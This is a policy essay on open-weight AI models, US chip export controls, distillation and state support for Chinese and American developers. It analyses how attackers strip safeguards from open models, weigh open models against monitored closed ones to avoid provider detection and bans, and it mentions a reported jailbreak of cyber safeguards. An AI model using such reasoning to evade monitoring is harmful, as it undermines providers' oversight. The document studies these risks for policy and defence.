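The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that open weights can make misuse worse, because people can remove the safeguards and use the model without oversight. It bases this on how the models work and on experiments, not on a count of incidents. It adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor use. Many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, so the report is mainly concerned with highly motivated attackers. Tse and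 colleagues similarly expect the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since others would struggle to run or retrain them.

Anthropic's cases give some support to the view that the marginal risk is low. Spies and criminals already get substantial help from closed models, so a new, less capable open model may add little to what they can do. But a closed provider can cut them off, so they might do better with a weaker open model.

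How much this matters depends on how long the attack takes. In an invented example, an attack succeeds half the time with a closed model if the provider does not interrupt it, and 30 per cent of the time with a weaker open model. The provider has a 3 per cent chance each day of detecting the attacker and ending the attack for good. The overall chance of success with the closed model after n days of work is

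0.5 × 0.97^n

With the closed model, a five-day attack has a 43 per cent chance of success, so the attacker would choose that model. For a 60-day attack the chance is only 8 per cent, and an attacker using the open model is nearly four times as likely to succeed. The two models offer equal chances for an attack of about 17 days. If a banned attacker can quickly return with a new account or a stolen key, the closed model remains the better choice for some longer attacks.

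According to Anthropic, ShinyHunters affiliates took about three hours to get from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Attackers that fast would gain little from open weights, while a spying operation that must keep rewriting its malware for months would gain more. Open models also make bans less effective, since everyone behind the 832 banned accounts could still download one. Each stronger open release improves the help available to people whom closed providers have turned away.

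In biology, Hong and colleagues measured the benefit of models over the internet alone, not the marginal risk of a new open model. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations still lack systematic comparisons with existing tools and models. A future trial could fill this gap by comparing people with the internet alone, people who also have the best existing open model, and people who have the new model instead.

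## What restrictions have done to the spread of capability

Any claim about what American chip restrictions have achieved depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. The Massachusetts biology trial could compare novices who had models with novices who did not, but there is no unrestricted China to compare with the one that has been under export controls for four years. Both governments also change several policies a year, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the restrictions.

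### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The effect of a policy is the difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome with the policy − outcome without it

A restriction's effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, but only the first can be observed. A before-and-after comparison uses the situation before the restriction as a stand-in for the second, which is reasonable only if little else would have changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese models trail American ones by nine months before a chip control and by six months two years later. The smaller lag wouldn't by itself show that the control had failed. If rising investment would have cut the lag to three months without the control, the control added three months. If the lag would have stayed at nine months, the control shortened it by three months, perhaps by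 forcing developers to use computing power more efficiently.

Economists usually estimate what would have happened without a policy by tracking the progress of a similar group that the policy did not affect. China has no good match. French developers can buy American chips, but France differs from China in so many other ways that comparing their models would show little about the effect of chip restrictions.

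The comparison is still useful for ruling causes out, since a policy can hardly have caused something that was well under way before anyone expected it. It can also give decent evidence of an effect when a sharp change follows a policy and nothing else happened at the time. That was rarely the case in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely direct effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| January | US eases licensing of some Nvidia and AMD chips for China | More computing power |
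| 31 May | US confirms that chip controls cover Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries | Less computing power |
| 12 June | US orders Anthropic to cut off foreigners from two models | Less access to American models |
| By November | OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen defences against distillation | Less training data from American models |
| 16 October | China requires registration of technology exports | More paperwork for releases |
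| 19 November | US rule on rented computing power takes effect | Less computing power |

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began considering them case by case (BIS, 2026). According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The May guidance mostly restated a 2023 requirement that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had put in doubt, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. If the leading Chinese models of early 2027 perform worse than expected, several of these changes could be responsible.

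### Chip controls and the short lag

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The best sign that this limits Chinese developers is Epoch AI's estimate, cited by ChinaTalk, that their largest training runs had reached only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026. Gomes writes that the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was roughly double what the most advanced models had used when the rule appeared in January 2025, which puts those models at about 5 × 10^25. On these rough figures, China's largest runs still used only two fifths of the compute that the leading American models had used 21 months earlier. Yet most estimates put China's capability lag at only four to eight months.

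Supporters of the controls stress the first number. If Chinese developers come this close with so little computing power, they would presumably come closer with more. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

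An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and fine-tuning spread innovation around the world. It accepts that controls may buy time and still impose real costs in chipmaking equipment.

Both sides could be right, because a control can cut a country's computing power severely and lengthen its capability lag by only a few months. Someone who thinks those months matter a great deal, for example because defenders could use them to patch software, would call that a success. The factual dispute is about how long the lag would be without controls, which neither number shows.

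It would help to know how Chinese developers get so much from so little computing power. One explanation is efficiency. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/r of a rival's compute can match the rival's model L months later, where

g = r^(12/L)

If a developer is eight months behind a rival that used 2.5 times as much compute, g is about 4. If the rival used five times as much, g is about 11. Better training methods alone might produce a fourfold improvement each year. An elevenfold one is much harder to believe, and would suggest that the developer had other help or that the compute estimates were wrong. Z.AI claims a large efficiency gain from a new design, which it says lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation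 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The controls may have encouraged such work, since a company short of chips has more reason to economise.

Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. The record up to November 2026 is therefore evidence about export controls that did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Renting explains how Chinese developers reached 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but not why their models were so capable for that amount of compute, because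 an estimate of training compute should count chips rented abroad as well as chips in China.

Distillation could explain that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleges that Moonshot used Anthropic's models and export-controlled Nvidia chips to train Kimi K3, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Anthropic has linked almost 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected extraction, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI may have been involved. The Chinese companies have denied such accusations or not commented.

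Assuming 1,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges contain 200 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of a training set of 35 trillion tokens. But developers usually use such answers in the much smaller fine-tuning stage, where they could matter far more. If distillation explains most of the short lag, chip controls would not have prevented it, and defences at American AI companies might do more.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

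BIS issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

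A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA cites from TechCrunch. VOA gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent because a chip from the newer Blackwell generation can score about 36,000.

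A rough calculation shows what a developer could still do below the threshold. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that (an assumed but typical figure), 750 chips deliver

750 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then take more than two years, and one the size of DeepSeek-V3's (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) would take a little over four months. The rule therefore obstructs the largest Chinese training runs on rented chips but still allows a company to train a smaller model or fine-tune a large one. A company could also rent just under the limit at several data centres, provided they are not linked to share work, though this would suit running many copies of a finished model better than training a new one.

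The rule covers chips already installed abroad as well as new shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that installed chips can need a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when somebody else uses the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

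Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for approved entities.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed that bill in January, but it has not become law. The rule is also hard to enforce because it depends on foreign data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

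The first effects were commercial. GSMinfo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. Chinese customers leaving the market could explain this 7 per cent drop, but so could new data centres. None of this measures capability, and a model trained under the new rule may not appear until well into 2027.

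### Reports of delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In late November, several outlets reported that American restrictions had delayed new models from Z.AI and Moonshot. These reports go back to one Reuters article of 26 November, which The Business Times carried, so they count as one piece of evidence. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Two of these people said that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so with four days of the month left. One of them attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. That person also said that Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. The remote-access rule had been in force for only a week, so it can explain little of the delay so far. Z.AI did not immediately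 comment.

The claim about Moonshot is a forecast. People familiar with the company said it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. GSMinfo leaves this condition out of its opening paragraph but includes it later. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on that pattern its next major model was not due until about January 2027.

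If the forecast comes true, its effect on the lag can be estimated from T, the number of months between a developer's releases. If the frontier keeps moving, a model that trails it by L months at release trails it by L + T months just before its successor appears. The average lag is therefore L + T/2, so lengthening T from six months to twelve adds three months. The lag of the best available open model would grow by less, since other Chinese developers publish at different times.

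The account of Z.AI is the most direct evidence that anti-distillation measures slow anyone down, but it comes from one anonymous person, and someone close to a delayed project has a reason to blame outsiders. Still, the account is consistent with another report relayed by GSMinfo, that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models when extracting answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder. If that report is accurate, the safeguards work, but one company's safeguards partly shift distillation to its competitors' models.

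These safeguards are mainly the work of private companies, so a regulator who attributed the whole delay to chip controls would credit the government with the safeguards' effect.

### The June order and OpenRouter

On 12 June 2026, BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. BIS cited a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards, according to Lawfare, a national security law journal. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. OpenAI soon agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

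The newspaper Dawn connected these events with growing interest in open Chinese models. It reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. These figures exclude other American providers such as xAI. The timing does not fit the explanation that the restriction sent customers to China, because about nine tenths of the period from January to June had already passed when the order came.

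The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models had taken more than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11 per cent in 2025. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) finds that Chinese models overtook American ones around 19 March and stayed ahead. The order cannot have caused either change.

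Price is a better explanation. An OpenRouter employee cited by The Decoder says Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* adds that American companies were moving from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, which made customers notice the cost. Journal du Net also credits a wave of new Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 in late April.

The order might still have sped up the shift. Chinese models reached nearly two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in July, but that could reflect the existing trend or Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out the day after the order. The release was not a response to the order, since Z.AI must have built the model earlier, though the company did advertise access without borders. Measuring the order's effect would require daily figures from before and after 12 June, and a way to separate that effect from the effect of GLM-5.2.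 Removing the two models probably had little direct effect on the shares, because the order did not cover Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4, the Claude models that NDTV Profit names among the most used in the week to 15 June.

The three American companies probably handled more tokens in June than in January, even though their share fell. That would be the case if total traffic grew by more than two thirds over that period, and Journal du Net found nearly eighteenfold growth over eleven months. A company's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026) calculates that Anthropic processed 12 to 13 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half of what customers spent.

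Some evidence suggests that the order affected expectations. The founder of a music start-up told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him see how dependent he had become on it, and that the episode was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Two or three interviews cannot show how many companies switched. The administration later reversed the order, according to CEPA, but the fear of losing access could outlast it.

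The evidence above covers only the order's commercial side effects. BIS said it issued the order because people might misuse the models for hacking, and market shares cannot show whether it prevented an attack. Any security benefit would have to be weighed against the loss to defenders, who could no longer use the models either.

### Releases withheld from Europe

Developers have sometimes withheld models from Europe without any order to do so. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its licence for Llama 3.2 gives people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions, but lets Europeans use products that others build with them. The exclusion does not cover the text-only versions. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo,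 an open model that generates video, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began more than a year after Meta's decision, so the decision should not be counted as an effect of those rules. Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was about data protection, and the company had just paused a plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta was also campaigning for looser European rules, which gave it an interest in blaming regulation, so its statement is good evidence of what it did but weaker evidence of why.

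These exclusions prevent some lawful uses but little misuse, because criminals will ignore a licence that a bank would probably follow. Measuring the loss of lawful uses would require comparing European companies that wanted the excluded models with similar companies elsewhere, and checking whether the European companies found equally good substitutes.

The AI Act's effect is even harder to isolate. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since August 2026, and Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June of that year because of an American order.

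### Where controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The possible chokepoints are the moment before publication, the computing power needed to train or run a model, and the services that host it.

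Only a control applied before publication can keep a model from everyone, and the United States currently has no general export control of that kind. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, which had never covered published weights. BIS can act against particular closed models, as the June order shows. China's draft catalogue would create a general control before publication by requiring a licence to export the weights of models above certain thresholds, although MOFCOM proposes to treat publication less strictly than a private transfer.

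Computing power is a more promising point of control because chips are physical objects that only a few companies make. Restricting it affects future models much more than existing ones. The November rule may slow the training of Moonshot's next model, but anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. Restrictions also become less effective as substitutes appear. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot is looking for computing power to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe should not avoid the rule, which applies worldwide to covered American chips, unless European operators fail to check or BIS fails to catch them. Using Chinese chips would avoid the rule completely, although they cannot yet fully replace what Moonshot rents abroad.

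Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order would affect ordinary companies far more than attackers with private copies, as would a ban on models that fail a federal review. It would not reduce what Chinese developers can build. The cost would fall on companies that rely on cheap models. The founder of one American start-up, quoted by CEPA, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would die instantly. He has an interest in the outcome, and many of those companies could presumably switch to American open models at a higher price or lower quality.

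An article in Just Security makes the broader objection that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt innovation and American influence. It proposes that officials judge the risk of each model and choose a suitable form of release, instead of trying to keep particular people away from public information. Its position on published weights is the same as Khawam's. Its alternative also amounts to a control before publication, so it works only on developers that the US government can reach, such as Meta. The government cannot require Moonshot to hold back the weights of its next model. It can only make the model slower and more expensive to train.

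## What industrial policy has done, and how it compares with restriction

Restricting Chinese developers does not give American start-ups a cheaper model to build on. Governments that want to change which models people use have therefore also turned to industrial policy. This is state support for a domestic industry through funding, computing power, procurement or promotion abroad. China has supported open technology for years. The United States began promoting open models in 2025, and the European Union has concentrated on computing power.

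### Chinese electricity, subsidies and customers

In its AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China's State Council set targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes support for both suppliers and customers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Other programmes subsidise what customers pay to use models, or buy licences to trained models outright.

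Chinese authorities are also customers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), cites a report that at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025. It also credits long-standing state spending on engineering education and research with training many of the people who now build the models.

Published amounts are scarce. Luong writes that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested "millions" in open-source AI, without a breakdown. But a rough calculation shows how little the electricity discount is worth for training. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest that Epoch AI attributes to a Chinese developer, takes about 14 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent efficiency. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour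 (both assumed figures), the bill is

14 million × 1.4 × $0.08 ≈ $1.6 million

Halving the electricity cost of a training run saves $0.8 million. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the total cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around 200 million (presumably dollars), so the saving is under half a per cent of that total. The discount may matter more for less efficient Chinese chips, which would use more power, and for serving millions of users, which takes far more power than one training run. Even so, data centres in these regions were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

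Nor have Chinese companies outspent American ones. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, and China's main cloud companies less than $40 billion. (Bank of America's estimate for China was up to $98 billion.)

### American and European support

The US government has so far given developers of open models more encouragement than money, mainly through the AI Action Plan. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, brings together 17 national laboratories with companies and universities, but its goal is scientific discovery, not a general open model. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese models want a "national American open-weight initiative". The initiative, which is still only a recommendation, would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to American frontier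 models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Companies have done more. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Nvidia published Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Meta followed with Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reports that Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher than it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents.

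Smaller American developers struggle to raise money. Arcee AI spent most of its remaining cash on a 33-day training run, and its chief executive says almost every leading venture capital firm turned the company down, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by the Chinese site ifeng. Supporters of public funding can argue that investors undervalue open models because the developer cannot charge for most of the benefit. But investors may have correctly judged that Arcee would not catch up with better-funded rivals.

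The European Commission announced its InvestAI plan in February 2025, hoping to mobilise €200 billion, most of it from companies. The total includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The EU also helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that is building open models for European languages with a budget of €37.4 million, not counting time on public supercomputers. France has supported Mistral directly. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a stake in the company, and the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement in January 2026 to use Mistral's models.

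The money for computing will take years to affect models because the data centres must be built first. OpenEuroLLM's budget is about a fifth of the Takshashila Institution's figure for the cost of a single frontier model, so the project is better suited to covering neglected languages than to matching Kimi K3.

### State support and commercial motives

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but was not the only cause. Their main counterexample is DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund with little or no direct state help. China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention.

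Luong sees a closer match between policy and results. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database rose more than tenfold, from 32 to 337, while the American number nearly tripled, from 213 to 622. But the United States added more models than China, 409 compared with 305, so China's faster growth partly reflects its low starting point. ChatGPT's release in 2022 would also have drawn Chinese companies into the field under almost any policy.

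Comparing Chinese companies with each other is more informative, because they all operate under the same national policy. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and that Alibaba published most of its Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its product director, Li Zixuan, says the leadership changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company could become famous for publishing a model and still earn money from hosted access. Li adds that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.AI had to publish its weights to enter that market.

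National plans had favoured openness since 2017, so DeepSeek's success explains the timing of Z.AI's decision better than policy does. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Chinese developers were short of chips and finance, so they made their models efficient and gave them away to win users, hoping to sell cloud and support services later. The state helped by educating engineers and buying installations, but these companies would have had good reasons to publish their models without that help.

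Luong's larger claim is that open models and Chinese industry reinforce each other through two feedback loops. In one, developers publish models, other people adapt them, and the adaptations contribute to the next generation. In the other, factories run small adapted models and collect data that isn't available on the web, which improves the models. If this is right, chip controls leave much of China's advantage intact, because a small model that inspects products does not need the most advanced chips.

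The evidence for the digital loop is decent. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a video-captioning model that ByteDance had built from one of Alibaba's. The evidence for the industrial loop is thinner. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The savings give the factory a reason to use AI, but they do not show that its data improved any later model. A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, and the factory may keep its data private. Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie described China's high-quality data in 2025 as "fragmented and scattered". To confirm the loop, a researcher would need to compare a model trained on factory data with the same model trained without it.

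### Which country's models people use

Chinese models lead on some measures of adoption and trail badly on others. Meinhardt and colleagues give figures from Hugging Face, and Luong cites a RAND study of visits to the websites of American and Chinese chatbots. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has an index of the existing models that governments outside the United States and China use to build their own. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers, analyses the results.

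| Measure | Date | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| New modified models on Hugging Face, by origin of the base model | September 2025 | 63% | Not given |
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | About 7% | 93% |
| Base models disclosed by government-backed projects | January 2026 | 14% | Nearly two thirds |

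The measures cover different people, because programmers download weights while ordinary users visit ChatGPT's website. The first two rows are more useful to a company that wants to know which models its software suppliers depend on, and the third is more useful to a regulator worried about what the public reads.

Downloads are a poor measure of use even among programmers. Automated systems may download the same file every time they start, while a company may download a model once and run it for a year. Airbnb told the House investigators that a customised Qwen model summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Those roughly 90 million summaries a year could in principle all come from one download, which would count the same as a download by a hobbyist who never opens the model.

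Hugging Face download counts also miss much of the activity in China, where, Luong notes, access to the site is restricted and Alibaba runs an alternative called ModelScope. About two thirds of Hugging Face downloads were of models in neither the Chinese nor the American group, so classifying a few popular models differently could reverse China's 1.3-point lead. Counts of modified models have a similar problem because they include compressed copies as well as new products.

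Payments to Chinese companies are also a poor guide to how much their models are used. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to the Chinese companies whose models they use, yet DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

### National models built on foreign weights

The CNAS index avoids some of these problems because it counts government-backed projects one by one. It listed 50 language-model projects by January 2026, and 40 of them disclosed how they were building their models. Nineteen used only an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both. Meta's Llama was the most common base, with 14 of the 36 disclosed uses, followed by Mistral with seven, Google's Gemma with six and Qwen with five.

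Qwen accounts for five of the base-model uses (14 per cent) and appears in five of the 23 projects that built on a base model (22 per cent). Four of those five projects began in 2025, two in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati model, K2-Think, appeared only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, an infrastructure project with American partners, so that partnership did not lead the developers to choose an American base model.

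The index dates the fifth project, Singapore's Sea-Lion, to its launch in 2023. But Meinhardt and colleagues describe Singapore's choice of Qwen3, released in April 2025, as recent. Dating projects by their launch can therefore put a switch to Chinese weights about two years too early.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) updates the count to mid-2026. Three fifths of the foreign base models were American, and Chinese models appeared in six countries, now including Egypt and Kazakhstan. Japan is not among them, although the Japanese company Rakuten built its AI 3.0 model on Chinese weights. The index covers only government-backed projects and depends on developers disclosing which base models they used, so it can miss nationally important models.

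About 40 per cent of the model projects now start from scratch, because more governments fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. These models are far behind the frontier, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. They can still be useful. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained, to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

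### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also promoted its models through diplomacy. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in the city. Its stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no G7 or EU country, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. By November, 38 countries had signed, and the agreement was due to take effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

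Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in the same week. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's diplomacy would have little influence without such models, and reports that China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional forums. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO, which offers access to models, with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which offered its members development finance. They quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

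That could affect whose safety evidence these countries rely on. If a ministry adopts a Chinese model together with Chinese test standards, it may never ask for an American or European report. So far this is only a prediction. WAICO cannot explain why some national models began using Qwen in 2025, because WAICO did not exist yet. Its members may want more than free weights. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran called for affordable access to computing power as well as models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Chatham House says China would weaken its own offer by limiting foreign downloads, a step officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

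### Delaying dangerous capability

Restriction should be better than industrial policy at delaying dangerous capability, since governments subsidise developers to speed them up. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. A founder seeking investment has some reason to stress a shortage, and Chinese models lag by only four to eight months in capability tests. His remark is good evidence of a shortage, but not of how much delay the restrictions cause.

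A slower developer does not always mean a longer wait for attackers. What matters for misuse is when they can download a capability:

months after the frontier = developer's capability lag + delay before publication

Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese company with plenty of chips matches the frontier after five months and sells hosted access for a year before it publishes the weights. Attackers then wait 17 months for the weights. Under chip controls, the company takes eight months to match the frontier, but it has too few chips to serve customers, so it publishes the weights at once. Attackers get them nine months sooner than they would have without the controls, even though the company took three months longer to catch up.

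This is an extreme case, but the mechanism is plausible. BOFIT, and Cheung and Wang, link Chinese openness partly to the shortage of computing power, and Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it. If the shortage encourages publication, chip controls may have delayed Chinese developers more than they delayed misuse.

Beijing can directly change the delay before publication. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the legal scholar Chen Bing under which developers would file basic models with regulators, frontier models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would generally stay unpublished. A similar rule for China's strongest models could delay attackers' access more than another American chip rule would. It would also conflict with promoting Chinese models abroad, so Beijing would have to give up some influence to gain the extra safety.

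### Changing who supplies the models

Restrictions have probably moved some customers away from Chinese models. The DeepSeek order excluded one supplier from civilian agencies, and Mint reports that Cursor told the House investigators it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and develops its own Grok models, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch. Even a willing company may need time to switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

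Support looks more promising for customers a ban does not cover. A good American open model could compete on the price, performance and flexibility that drew companies to Chinese models, whereas a procurement ban does not change how the models compare. Llama's position in the CNAS index shows that a free American model can win over foreign governments. However, Meta paid for Llama itself, so this is evidence that a good free model is valuable, not that a subsidy works. The American government has not paid for a comparable model.

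Customers also need to know that the next version will come. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes part of China's lead to irregular American releases, which leave developers unable to plan. Restrictions can add to this uncertainty. CNAS recommends that Washington make access to American technology more predictable, because the fear of losing it drives governments to build their own. The June order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models made access less predictable.

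### Paying for safer open models

A ban can reduce how many people use a published model, but it cannot make the model safer. Governments can require tests before the next release, as the EU does for systemic-risk models, though enforcement there is too recent to have produced measurable results. Governments can also make safety a condition of public funding.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. He warns that it will otherwise leave open models to China, whose developers already publish most of the capable ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain that needs less public money. Leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. They would receive it in return for publishing capable open-weight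 models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The best technical evidence for this approach is the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on filtering training data, although nobody has shown that the method works on frontier models. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for such filtering because customers rarely ask whether a model lacks knowledge about viruses, so it is sensible for a government to fund it.

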